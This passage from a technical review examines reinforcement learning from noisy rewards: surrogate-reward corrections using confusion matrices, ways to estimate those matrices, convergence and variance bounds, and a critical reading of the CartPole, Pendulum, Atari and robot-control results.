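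Very fine intervals also make the inversion unstable. If a sensor is typically off by two units, true rewards of −5.0 and −5.1 produce almost the same observations. With intervals a tenth of a unit wide, neighbouring rows of C are therefore nearly equal, and its inverse contains very large numbers. Small errors in C can then change the surrogates greatly. Patrini and colleagues warn of the same problem for label noise and suggest mixing the noise matrix with the identity matrix, which represents no noise, before inverting the result.

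### Convergence and the number of samples

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-values for the true rewards. The theorem applies to an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The step sizes α_t must satisfy two conditions:

Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞

The condition on the left ensures that the steps are large enough in total to correct any bad starting value. The one on the right ensures that they shrink fast enough for the random errors to average out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfies both. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, because each state-action pair has its own estimate.

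The proof follows the standard one for Q-learning. Each update moves an estimate towards a target whose average error is at most γ times the largest error in the current estimates. Since γ is less than 1, the errors shrink over time. This argument requires the reward to have the correct mean and bounded variance, and the surrogate has both if C is invertible.

Q-learning with uncorrected two-level rewards and a positive J also converges, but to different values. In a task that never ends, it converges to J · Q* + ρ⁺/(1 − γ), where Q* is the optimal Q-value for the true rewards. These values have the same best action as Q*, so the theorem matters more for noise that changes the best policy, as in the three-level example.

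Convergence alone gives no idea of how long learning takes. Wang and colleagues therefore also study a simplified algorithm, phased Q-learning, in which the agent can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. In each of T phases, it draws the same number of samples for every state and action, then updates all its values. The following number of samples is enough:

O( |S| |A| T / (ε² (1 − γ)² det(C)²) · log(|S| |A| T / δ) )

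Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and O means "up to a constant factor". With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy comes within ε of the best possible return from every state. Halving either ε or the determinant quadruples the number of samples needed.

The proof requires a number of samples proportional to the larger of 1/(1 − γ)² and M²/det(C)², but the published formula keeps only 1/det(C)². It omits the first term, which accounts for randomness in the next state, and the factor M², which is 4 for two reward levels but 289 for the pendulum's 17. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 10,000, and for two reward levels the second exceeds it only if J is below 0.02. The factor 1/det(C)² therefore best describes how noise affects the number of samples needed when the reward is the main source of uncertainty.

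### The price in variance

The surrogate has the right average, but individual values lie further apart. For rewards between 0 and R_max, Wang and colleagues prove that

Var(r*) ≤ Var(r̂) ≤ M² · R_max² / det(C)²

For rewards of 0 and 1, the upper limit on the variance is 4/J². The surrogate reward takes only two values, 1/J apart, so its variance is at most 1/(4J²), a sixteenth of that limit. The variance is exactly ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)/J² for a correct answer and ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)/J² for a wrong one. The table compares two checkers.

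| | J = 0.7 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Surrogate for an observed 1 | 1.286 | 6 |
| Surrogate for an observed 0 | −0.143 | −4 |
| Standard deviation for a correct answer | 0.57 | 5.0 |
| Observations needed to average a correct answer to within about 0.1 | 33 | 2,500 |
| Factor 1/J² in the sample bound | 2.0 | 100 |

At J = 0.7, the correction adds little variance to the rewards. At J = 0.1, a correct answer earns 6 half the time and −4 the other half, and the agent has to learn from these rewards that the answer is worth 1.

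With more levels, the determinant can overstate the effect of the noise. Suppose each of 17 levels appears correctly 90% of the time and otherwise as one of the other 16, each equally likely. The determinant is then 0.17, so 1/det(C)² is about 36, and multiplying by M² gives more than 10,000. Yet the surrogates are only 12% further apart than the true levels.

Most of the slowdown in learning comes from the noise rather than the surrogate, since less informative observations take longer to learn from under any method. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, show this for bandit problems, which have a single state and several actions with unknown average rewards. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. For rewards of 0 and 1 with known error rates, they prove a lower limit on the long-run regret of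 any algorithm that does well on all such problems, and give two algorithms that reach it. The regret of these algorithms is at most proportional to 1/J², so its upper limit is 49 times higher at J = 0.1 than at J = 0.7. When two actions have similar average rewards, the lower limit also grows roughly as 1/J².

Privacy motivated their work. In randomised response, a survey method that Warner proposed in 1965, people use something like a coin flip to disguise their answers to sensitive questions. The survey's designers choose the error rates, so this is a rare case in which the confusion matrix is known exactly and the errors are truly random.

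Even with the true matrix, the surrogate does not always help. Chen and colleagues gave the method the true matrix on four simulated robot tasks and compared it with PPO trained on the uncorrected rewards. The surrogate performed well on Hopper and Reacher but did worse than plain PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The surrogate depends only on the observed reward and does not use earlier rewards for similar states and actions. The method also has a scaling factor that strongly affects performance and cannot be tuned properly without the true rewards.

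### Mixing observed and surrogate rewards

Wang and colleagues offer a compromise that keeps some of the bias in return for less variance:

r_mix = (1 − η) · r̃ + η · r̂

At η = 1, the agent learns only from the surrogate reward, and at η = 0 only from the uncorrected reward. The paper's algorithm and experiments follow this convention, but its main text swaps the two weights, so anyone reimplementing the method from the text alone could accidentally turn the correction off.

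In the three-level example, half the correction (η = 0.5) is enough to put the average rewards in the right order. The true levels 0, 1 and 2 receive averages of 0.15, 1 and 1.4, and an observed 2 counts as 4.14 instead of the 6.29 it gets under the full correction. Any η above 1/6 gives the right order. But the averages are no longer proportional to the true levels, so some policies that mix good and bad outcomes may still be ranked wrongly.

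With two reward levels, mixing r̃ into r̂ lowers the variance, but the agent needs just as many observations to tell right answers from wrong ones, because any mix is only a shifted and rescaled version of r̃. For the checker with J = 0.1, setting η = 0.5 lowers the standard deviation for a correct answer from 5 to 2.75 and narrows the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers by the same proportion, from 1 to 0.55. Smaller rewards can still make training more stable, but so can smaller steps. GRPO's normalisation removes such shifts and rescalings, so El Mansouri and colleagues apply their correction after it.

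### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume a known matrix that is the same in every state, and errors that occur afresh at each observation.

In most tasks, the confusion matrix isn't known beforehand, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from repeated observations. Natarajan and colleagues tested how wrong estimates affect classifiers by giving their methods error rates that were off by 0.1 to 0.4. On six data sets, accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was with the correct rates.

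Reward learning can be more sensitive to errors in the noise rates. Suppose the true rates are 0.1 and 0.2, but the designers believe that the first, ρ⁺, is 0.05. They then divide by 0.75 instead of 0.7, and a true reward of 0 becomes (0.1 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.067 on average. This does no harm if all episodes have the same length. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit, however, an agent could again collect more by wandering than by leaving, here after 15 steps.

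If the error rates differ between states, correcting with a single matrix leaves a bias in each state. Suppose ρ⁺ is 0 in half of the states and 0.2 in the other half, while ρ⁻ is 0.2 everywhere. A correction based on the average, ρ⁺ = 0.1, gives a true 0 an average of −0.143 in the accurate states and +0.143 in the noisy ones, which biases the agent toward the noisy states. Wang and colleagues show that using a separate matrix for each state removes this bias and preserves convergence, but this requires knowing every matrix. The smallest determinant then sets the sample and variance bounds. A single state with J = 0.1 raises the factor in the sample bound to 100, even if J is 0.9 everywhere else.

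The assumption of fresh errors is the hardest to satisfy with automatic checkers. If the string-matching checker rejects a correct "0.5" every time, the surrogates from the first example always give that answer −0.143, so its average reward never gets closer to 1. The correction is wrong for this answer, though it may still be right on average over all correct answers.

The same concern applies to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), which builds a reward correction of this kind into PPO. A vision-based judge evaluates whether the agents have completed their computer tasks, and the correction treats its verdicts as a noisy binary reward. If the judge makes the same error every time on a particular final screen, the agent's average reward for reaching that screen remains wrong after the correction.

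## Estimating the confusion matrix without seeing true rewards

Wang and colleagues estimate the confusion matrix from repeated observations, because an agent that never sees the true rewards cannot count the errors directly. If an action in a given state always has the same true reward, and the agent is more likely to observe that reward than any particular wrong value, then the most frequent observation is probably the true reward. The agent can then count the other observations as errors.

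### Voting on repeated observations

The procedure runs alongside ordinary training:

1. The agent starts with the identity matrix, which means no correction. It stores every observed reward under the state and action that produced it.
2. Once it has stored enough rewards, it takes the most frequent level for each state-action pair as that pair's true reward, breaking ties at random.
3. It pools all pairs with the same guessed level j. The share of their observations that equal k becomes the entry in row j, column k of the matrix.
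4. It inverts the matrix and learns from the resulting surrogate rewards.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 as new rewards arrive, and keeps only recent ones once its memory is full.

Here is an invented example with five state-action pairs and true error rates of ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2.

| Pair | True reward (hidden) | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
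| B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The guess for E is wrong because the agent has tried it only five times and noise happened to flip three of the rewards. A, B and E together have 35 observations, of which five are 1, so the estimate of ρ⁺ is 5/35 = 0.143. C and D have 30 observations, of which six are 0, so the estimate of ρ⁻ is 0.2. With these rates, an observed 1 counts as 1.304 and an observed 0 as −0.217.

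After 20 more visits, E has five 0s and twenty 1s, and its guessed reward changes to 1. A and B now give ρ⁺ = 3/30 = 0.1, while C, D and E give ρ⁻ = 11/55 = 0.2. The surrogates become 1.286 and −0.143, which are the correct values. A pair that the agent has tried only once also gets these surrogates, since all pairs share one matrix.

With few observations per pair, the estimated error rates are too low. If the agent has tried every pair exactly once, the vote agrees with the only observation and the estimated matrix shows no noise. If each pair has three observations, the true error rates are 0.3, and there are equally many pairs at each reward level, the estimates average 0.21. The detailed version of the algorithm can have this problem because it checks only the total number of stored rewards, so some pairs may have just one or two.

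The vote needs more observations to become reliable when the noise is higher. At an error rate of 0.2, the majority is wrong for 6% of pairs after five observations and 0.4% after 15. At an error rate of 0.4, it is wrong for 32% after five, 21% after 15 and 2% after 101.

Limiting the memory lets the estimate follow noise that changes over time. Wang and colleagues tested this with Q-learning in a small MDP where only one state gives a reward of 1. Over 70,000 steps, they changed the pair (ρ⁺, ρ⁻) from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.1), then (0.3, 0.2), and finally (0.1, 0.2). The estimated matrix adjusted after each change. A shorter memory adjusts faster but leaves fewer observations for each vote.

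### Dawid and Skene's method for error-prone raters

The idea of estimating error rates without knowing the true answers comes from research on combining answers from several people. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) used repeated and sometimes conflicting answers to the same medical questions to estimate how often entries in patient records were wrong when nobody knew the patient's true response. A rater who often disagrees with what the others' answers suggest probably makes many errors.

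Their method alternates between two calculations. Given the current guess of each rater's confusion matrix, it computes how probable each true answer is for each patient:

P(true answer is c) ∝ p_c × (product over raters of the probability that the rater gives the observed answer when the truth is c)

Here p_c is the share of patients whose true answer is c. The method then recounts each rater's errors, weighting each possible true answer by its probability, and updates p_c in the same way. The two calculations repeat until the estimates converge. This is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as a slow but sure way to find maximum-likelihood estimates.

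After pair E's first five observations, the vote treats E as a true 0. With the error rates estimated at that point, and assuming both levels are equally common, the formula gives a 28% probability that E is a true 1. EM would instead count 28% of E's observations towards the row for a true 1 and the rest towards the row for a true 0, so an early wrong guess does less harm.

Wang and colleagues also use one matrix for all observations, as if a single rater had judged every pair many times. This suits a single noisy sensor, but if the rewards come from several human instructors, separate matrices would let the agent give more weight to the reliable ones. A simple vote would give the wrong answer if three novices shared a misconception and the one expert disagreed. Later variants also allow for differences between items. *Deep Learning from Crowds* mentions one from 2009 that estimates how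 difficult each image is to classify. A reward estimator would need a similar adjustment if some states produce more errors than others.

### When the vote finds the right matrix

Voting requires the true reward for each state-action pair to be deterministic. Without noise, an action that earns 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise produces the same observations as an action that always earns 1 under a false-negative rate of 0.2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their estimator to deterministic rewards. If the agent applies the estimator to the noiseless action and ρ⁺ is 0, it corrects each observed 1 to 1.25 and estimates the action's average reward as 1 instead of 0.8.

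The observations must also be independent repeats of the same situation. If a checker makes the same mistake every time, the vote is unanimous and the estimator records no error. Exact repeats are rare in tasks with continuous states and actions, so Chen and colleagues gave Wang and colleagues' method the true matrix in their simulated robot tasks instead of having it estimate one.

Finally, the true level must be the most frequent observation in its row of the matrix. Chen and colleagues call this property mode-preserving, and their own method needs it too. With two levels, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ must both be below 0.5. This is stricter than requiring a positive J, which only requires the two rates to add up to less than 1.

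For example, suppose a true 1 is observed as 0 with probability ρ⁻ = 0.6 and a true 0 is observed as 1 with probability ρ⁺ = 0.1, so J = 0.3. If the confusion matrix is known, the correction still recovers the true reward on average. It replaces an observed 1 with 3 and an observed 0 with −0.333, so a true 1 averages 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.333 = 1. But if the matrix has to be estimated by majority vote, then with enough data the vote assigns a true reward of 0 to every pair, because even a true 1 appears as 0 in 60% of cases.

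If half of the observations come from true 1s, a quarter of all observations are 1, and the estimator records a false-positive rate of 0.25. No pair remains to fill the other row of the matrix. If that row keeps its starting values, an observed 1 counts as 1 and an observed 0 as −0.333. True 1s then average 0.2 and true 0s average −0.2, and more data does not bring these averages closer to 1 and 0. True 1s still average more than true 0s, which is enough when all episodes have the same length. However, the average penalty of 0.2 for each true 0 may lead the agent to end episodes early if it can.

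With three levels, correcting the rewards using the vote can make them worse. In the earlier three-level example, where noise turned a 2 into a 0 60% of the time, the uncorrected rewards averaged 1.0 for a true 1 and 0.8 for a true 2. The vote assigns a reward of 0 to every pair worth 2. If the three kinds of pair are equally common and the empty row keeps its starting values, the surrogates average 1.0 for a true 1 and 0.32 for a true 2. The correction therefore pushes the average for a true 2 further below the average for a true 1, whereas the true matrix would have put them in the right order.

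Estimating a separate matrix for each state is even harder, because the votes for a state come only from the actions available there. If all those actions have the same true reward, the observations contain no information about the other rows of that state's matrix.

### Other ways to identify the matrix

Repeated observations contain more information than the vote uses. In the example with ρ⁻ = 0.6 and ρ⁺ = 0.1, a pair with 20 observations typically has about eight 1s if its true reward is 1 and about two if it is 0. The vote usually assigns 0 to both kinds of pair, but their counts form two clusters.

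Three independent observations per pair are enough to locate these clusters, given enough pairs. Let π be the share of pairs with a true reward of 1, a = 1 − ρ⁻ the probability that a true 1 appears as 1, and b = ρ⁺ the probability that a true 0 does. The probabilities that one, two or three observations of the same pair are all 1 are

m₁ = πa + (1 − π)b

m₂ = πa² + (1 − π)b²

m₃ = πa³ + (1 − π)b³

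The agent can measure all three, and they determine the sum and the product of a and b:

a + b = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²)

ab = (a + b) · m₁ − m₂

In the example, with π = 0.5, the measured values would approach 0.25, 0.085 and 0.0325. The sum of a and b is then 0.5 and their product is 0.04, so one of them must be 0.4 and the other 0.1.

The equations do not determine which of the two values, 0.4 or 0.1, belongs to the true 1s. If it is 0.4, then ρ⁻ = 0.6, ρ⁺ = 0.1 and J = 0.3. If it is 0.1, then ρ⁻ = 0.9, ρ⁺ = 0.4 and J = −0.3. Assuming that J is positive selects the first case. This assumption is weaker than the one the vote requires, because it allows either error rate to exceed 0.5.

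The method fails when m₂ − m₁² is zero. This quantity equals π(1 − π)J², so both reward levels must occur. The rates become hard to estimate when J is small or one level is rare.

Designers who know some true rewards don't need these assumptions. If they check 100 cases with a true reward of 1 and find that 60 appear as 0, they can estimate ρ⁻ as 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05. This works for any error rates, including those that make J negative. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), whom Wang and colleagues cite, use the same idea to estimate the noise in a large set of labels from a small set of trusted ones. Patrini and colleagues don't need trusted labels, but they assume that every class has some examples that certainly belong to it. They train a classifier on the noisy labels and use its predicted probabilities for those examples as the rows of the matrix.

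Another option is to avoid estimating the matrix. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, a 2021 follow-up to Wang and colleagues' work, proposes Peer PL, a method for learning from noisy rewards and imperfect demonstrations. The paper proves that Peer PL recovers the best policy, as it would with clean supervision.

### CartPole and Pendulum

Wang and colleagues tested their method on two control tasks and seven Atari games. They set the amount of noise with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

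C = (1 − ω) · I + ω · N

I is the identity matrix, and N determines how errors change the reward level. Under symmetric noise, N reverses the order of the levels, so the highest becomes the lowest and vice versa. Under "rand-one" noise, each level can turn into only one other level, chosen at random. Under "rand-all" noise, errors are distributed over all levels in random proportions.

CartPole is the pole-balancing task from the earlier example. Episodes last at most 200 steps, and ω is the probability that noise turns a +1 into a −1. To apply the vote, the researchers divided the continuous states into 80 groups. Grouping did no harm here because all states have the same true reward. Training lasted 10,000 steps, which gives about 60 observations per state-action pair if the agent tries all pairs equally often.

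The table gives average scores over the last 30 episodes. Deep SARSA, DQN and dueling DQN are neural-network methods related to Q-learning. The cross-entropy method (CEM) instead tries many policies, keeps those with the highest total rewards and generates similar ones.

| ω | Rewards used | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Observed | 170.0 | 98.1 | 165.2 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
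| 0.1 | Known matrix | 165.8 | 108.9 | 173.6 | 200.0 | 181.4 |
| 0.1 | Estimated matrix | 181.9 | 99.3 | 171.5 | 200.0 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | Observed | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.3 | Known matrix | 149.3 | 85.9 | 152.4 | 175.3 | 198.7 |
| 0.3 | Estimated matrix | 161.1 | 82.2 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | Observed | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | Known matrix | 177.6 | 87.1 | 151.4 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
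| 0.7 | Estimated matrix | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

The scores mostly follow from the average observed reward per step, which is +0.8 at ω = 0.1, +0.4 at 0.3 and −0.4 at 0.7. When this average is positive, the uncorrected agent learns to balance, so the correction adds only a few points in most cases. At ω = 0.7, where the average is negative, all five algorithms do badly without the correction and recover with it.

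The correction already improves CEM greatly at ω = 0.3, perhaps because CEM compares the total rewards of whole episodes. The correction increases the average reward per step from 0.4 to 1, but the standard deviation only from 0.92 to 1.31, so long episodes are easier to tell from short ones even though it adds no information to individual rewards.

The differences of a few points at ω = 0.1 may be due to chance. The learning curves cover ten runs per setting, but the scores seem to come from only three runs, like the nearly identical scores in the paper's appendix.

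Wang and colleagues also tested averaging with and without the correction, to check whether reducing the variance would be enough by itself. They replaced each reward with the mean over a sequence of 100, a simple version of Romoff and colleagues' method. At ω = 0.7, DQN scored 15.6 with averaged observed rewards, 189.3 with estimated surrogates and 195.9 with averaged surrogates. Averaging by itself cannot help an agent whose average reward has the wrong sign. Averaging the surrogates improved the scores of four of the five algorithms at this noise level, but lowered CEM's from 83.0 to 79.5.

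For Pendulum, which has 17 reward levels, the researchers trained two algorithms for continuous actions, DDPG under rand-one noise and NAF under rand-all noise. Scores closer to zero are better.

| ω | Rewards used | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Observed | −1.03 | −4.48 |
| 0.1 | Known matrix | −0.87 | −0.89 |
| 0.1 | Estimated matrix | −0.90 | −1.13 |
| 0.3 | Observed | −1.23 | −4.52 |
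| 0.3 | Known matrix | −1.03 | −1.15 |
| 0.3 | Estimated matrix | −1.05 | −1.36 |
| 0.7 | Observed | −8.76 | −7.35 |
| 0.7 | Known matrix | −1.09 | −2.26 |

The estimated matrix did almost as well as the known one, even though the vote's assumptions hold only approximately here. Wang and colleagues divided the states into a grid of 16,000 cells. Two states in the same cell can have true rewards at different levels, and the estimator then counts a real difference as noise. The researchers found that the fineness of the grid had very little effect on the estimate.

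They report no Pendulum scores with an estimated matrix at ω = 0.7. Under rand-one noise, the vote would fail at that noise rate because one wrong value would appear in 70% of observations and the true value in only 30%. Under rand-all noise, the errors are spread over 17 levels, so the true value would usually remain the most frequent. Whether the vote works therefore depends on how common the most frequent wrong value is, which the total error rate alone does not determine.

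### How voting could have worked at a noise weight of 0.7

The CartPole scores with an estimated matrix at ω = 0.7 are puzzling. DQN balanced the pole for 189.3 steps on average, but the corrected rewards should have discouraged balancing. In every state, 70% of the observations are −1, so the vote should choose −1 for nearly every state-action pair, and the estimator would then count the +1s as errors. If the row for +1 kept its starting values, an observed +1 would stay +1, an observed −1 would count as −1.86, and each step would average −1. This would give the agent a stronger incentive to drop the pole than the uncorrected rewards did.

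The appendix plots estimated error rates that quickly approach the true ones at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The estimates above 0.5 are also puzzling, because a majority vote between two reward levels cannot produce them. The winning level always accounts for at least half of a state-action pair's observations, so the estimated error rate is at most 0.5.

No statistical method can determine the noise rate from these observed rewards alone. If every step truly earns +1 and noise flips 70% of the rewards, the observations look the same as if every step truly earned −1 and noise flipped 30%. The agent should keep the pole up in the first case and drop it in the second. The method with three observations also fails, because only one true reward level occurs and m₂ − m₁² is zero. The estimator must therefore have used some information besides the observed rewards.

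One candidate is Wang and colleagues' statement that noise in their CartPole setup never turns a −1 into a +1. An estimator that used this fact could set a pair's true reward to +1 after a single +1, count the −1s as errors, and arrive at 0.7. But neither the paper nor its appendix describes such a step, and the instructions for the accompanying code, *RL with Perturbed Rewards*, list only the noise settings and commands.

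The scores at 0.7 therefore show that surrogate rewards work under heavy noise when the confusion matrix is correct, but they are not evidence that majority voting can find that matrix. At 0.1 and 0.3, the conditions for majority voting hold, and the results support it.

### Atari games

In the Atari experiments, the agent sees a stack of four screen images and almost never sees exactly the same stack twice, so Wang and colleagues treated 32 adjacent observations as a single state. They kept the rewards of the latest 1,000 such states and re-estimated the matrix every 100 steps. They trained PPO for 50 million steps per game, or 30 million for Pong, with three runs per setting.

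The table gives the average scores for five games. The last column is the change from the observed rewards, as reported in the paper.

| ω | Rewards used | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Observed | 1,835 | 1,239 | 4,609 | 1,709 | 849 | |
| 0.1 | Known matrix | 1,737 | 3,967 | 7,586 | 2,547 | 1,611 | +70.4% |
| 0.1 | Estimated matrix | 2,844 | 5,515 | 5,669 | 2,295 | 2,334 | +84.6% |
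| 0.3 | Observed | 538 | 920 | 2,600 | 1,110 | 409 | |
| 0.3 | Known matrix | 1,669 | 4,220 | 4,172 | 1,470 | 728 | +119.8% |
| 0.3 | Estimated matrix | 1,543 | 4,094 | 2,589 | 1,591 | 262 | +80.8% |
| 0.7 | Observed | 495 | 380 | 127 | 492 | 0 | |
| 0.7 | Known matrix | 1,806 | 4,089 | 4,970 | 1,448 | 493 | +757.4% |
| 0.7 | Estimated matrix | 1,618 | 4,529 | 2,792 | 1,917 | 329 | +648.9% |

The headline gains with an estimated matrix, 84.6% at ω = 0.1 and 80.8% at ω = 0.3, are calculated from the summed scores of the five games, so games with large point gains affect them most. At ω = 0.1, the sums give 82.2% rather than 84.6%. Carnival accounts for half of the total gain at ω = 0.1 and 70% at ω = 0.3. Without Carnival, the gains are 46% and 29%.

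The correction did not help in every game. With an estimated matrix at ω = 0.3, Seaquest's score fell by 36%, from 409 to 262, and Phoenix's was practically unchanged. With the known matrix at ω = 0.1, Alien's score fell by 5%. The paper gives no measure of spread for these scores, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences would persist with more runs.

Grouping adjacent frames conflicts with the assumption that all observations of a state have the same true reward. In all of these games except Pong, the rewards are 0 or 1. If one frame in a group of 32 truly earns 1, the others earn 0, and both error rates are 0.1, the agent observes about four 1s. The vote gives 0, so the estimator counts all four as false positives, including the real reward, and estimates ρ⁺ as 0.125. Very few groups contain mostly 1s, so the estimator has almost no data about false negatives.

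Despite these flaws, the correction may be useful. If the row for a true 1 keeps its starting values, the corrected reward averages −0.03 for a true 0 and 0.89 for a true 1, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 without correction. The correction mainly removes the average reward of 0.1 that the agent receives for every uneventful frame. Over 32 frames, those rewards add up to about 3, more than the one real reward, so the uncorrected agent learns mostly to stay alive. However, the surrogates average zero by construction over all groups with a guessed reward of 0, so the estimator records more false positives as the agent plays better and earns more real rewards.

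The large gains at ω = 0.7 raise the same question as in CartPole. If noise flips both 0 and 1 with probability 0.7, J is −0.4 and an uncorrected agent learns to avoid points. Correcting with the known matrix restores the right sign. A majority vote would turn most 0s into 1s and leave the sign reversed, yet the agents with an estimated matrix did well. Wang and colleagues report using both symmetric and asymmetric noise for these scores but don't say which games had which, so flips may have been less frequent in some games.

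The Pong learning curves use a known confusion matrix and symmetric noise at weights from 0.6 to 0.9. The noise swaps +1 and −1 but leaves 0 unchanged, so the uncorrected reward favours losing points throughout this range. PPO still learned to win when trained with surrogate rewards.

### Whether corrected noise helps exploration

In some CartPole runs with light noise, agents learned faster from surrogate rewards than from the true ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more. They give the same explanation for cases where an estimated matrix did better than the known one.

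The CartPole agents chose actions at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimated values. Noise in the rewards shifts these estimates up and down, which may lead an agent to try actions it would otherwise neglect.

Chen and colleagues saw something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Plain PPO scored 2,123 with clean rewards but about 2,700 with zero-mean random noise added. They, too, suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore, and note that other researchers have repeatedly observed the effect. But their agents improved without any correction, so the noise itself would be the cause. The effect also depends on the task, as the same noise lowered PPO's scores on two other robots, Walker2d and Reacher.

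Exploration is a less convincing explanation for the advantage of estimated matrices. If the estimate is accurate, the surrogate rewards and their noise are almost the same as with the known matrix. But in Alien at ω = 0.1, the agents scored 2,844 with the estimated matrix and 1,737 with the known one. Either the estimate was wrong in a way that happened to help, or the three runs differed by chance.

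Wang and colleagues did not test their guess. One could add zero-mean noise to the true rewards, with the same variance as the surrogates, and record how many different states the agent visits. If exploration is the reason, agents trained with the added noise should visit more states and learn faster than agents trained with clean rewards.

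## Replacing rewards with a learned prediction

Wang and colleagues' surrogate is computed from the latest observed reward and the confusion matrix. Earlier rewards for the same action in the same state help to estimate the matrix but don't otherwise affect the surrogate. A reward predictor makes fuller use of past rewards by learning the usual reward in each situation, and the agent learns from that prediction instead of the reward it has just received.

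Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network R̂ for this purpose by minimising the squared error (r̃ − R̂)². The prediction then takes the place of the observed reward when the agent updates its values:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R̂ + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under its current policy. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same, so the method works with most algorithms that learn values.

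An untrained network makes arbitrary predictions, which made learning diverge in some runs. Romoff and colleagues therefore started with a mixture of observed and predicted rewards and phased out the observed rewards over the first fifth of training.

### How averaging lowers the variance

The effect is easiest to calculate for an agent that keeps a table instead of a network. Suppose it predicts the average of the N rewards it has seen in the same situation, including the latest. With the observed reward, the target of the update is G = r̃ + γV(s′), and its variance is

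Var(G) = Var(r̃) + Var(γV(s′)) + 2 Cov(r̃, γV(s′))

With the predicted reward, the target is Ĝ = R̂ + γV(s′). The average of N independent rewards has a variance of Var(r̃)/N. Its covariance with γV(s′) also falls to 1/N, because only one of the N rewards came with this particular next state. Subtracting one variance from the other gives

Var(Ĝ) − Var(G) = −(1 − 1/N) · [ Var(r̃) + 2 Cov(r̃, γV(s′)) ]

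The prediction therefore lowers the variance for every N above 1 as long as the bracketed term is positive, which it always is when the covariance is zero or positive. The covariance is zero when the reward depends only on the state and action, and Romoff and colleagues expect it to be positive in most other cases.

Replacing the reward with a prediction can increase the target's variance when the reward and the next state's value have negative covariance. Suppose an action either gives a reward of 10 and leads to a state worth 0, or gives no reward and leads to a state worth 10, with equal probability and no discounting. The target is 10 both times, so its variance is zero. A predictor that ignores the next state predicts 5 each time, so the target becomes 5 or 15. Zero-mean noise makes such cases less likely because it adds to Var(r̃) and leaves the covariance unchanged.

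An agent that updates its estimates in small steps already averages out much of the noise, so the predictor helps most when the steps are large. In a task with a single state and no future rewards, a step size of 0.5 keeps the variance of the value estimate at a third of a single reward's variance, however long training lasts. Using predictions based on 100 rewards lowers it to about a hundredth of a single reward's variance. The predictor can also keep using old rewards after the policy changes, because the reward for an action in a given state doesn't depend on the policy, unlike returns, which go out of date.

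Romoff and colleagues first tested the tabular version on a chain of five states. The agent always moves from left to right, and each state gives a fixed reward (1, 2 or 5) with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Over 100 episodes, learning from predicted rewards gave more accurate values than learning from sampled rewards, and the values stayed accurate at high learning rates. A chain of ten states gave similar results.

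The dependence on N also matters for language models. *DeepSeekMath*'s GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of its group, and *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this average is unbiased but more variable for smaller groups.

### Choosing what the predictor sees

The predictor's input can be the state alone, the state and action, or the state, action and next state. The predictor averages over any information it is not given. If the reward depends on the action but the predictor is given only the state, it predicts the same reward for good and bad actions in that state.

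This happened in two of Romoff and colleagues' four simulated robot tasks. The rewards there include a penalty for large motor forces, which depends on the action. On Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, PPO scored −6.5 without noise, but −99.9 with a predictor that was given only the state. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the score fell from 1,392 to 174.

Adding inputs makes the prediction harder to learn, so it does not always improve scores. In HalfCheetah, predicting from the state and action gave higher scores than predicting from the full transition at every level of Gaussian noise. In Hopper, predicting from the state alone worked best at the highest noise level. For Atari games, Romoff and colleagues used only the state, because points often arrive several steps after the action that earned them.

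### Results on robots and Atari games

In the main robot tests, the reward predictor took the full transition as input. Romoff and colleagues trained PPO for one million steps, with ten runs per setting, on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Reacher. They compared the predictor with ordinary PPO and with a version of PPO whose value network also learned to predict rewards but still used the observed ones for its updates.

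They either added Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the reward, or replaced the reward with a random number between −1 and 1 with probability ε ("uniform" noise). The table gives the average gain over the better baseline.

| σ or ε | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.6% | −7.6% |
| 0.1 | +29% | +84% |
| 0.2 | +74% | +98% |
| 0.3 | +90% | +184% |
| 0.4 | +176% | +557% |

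These percentages come from the formula

gain = (score with predictor − best baseline) / |best baseline − random policy|

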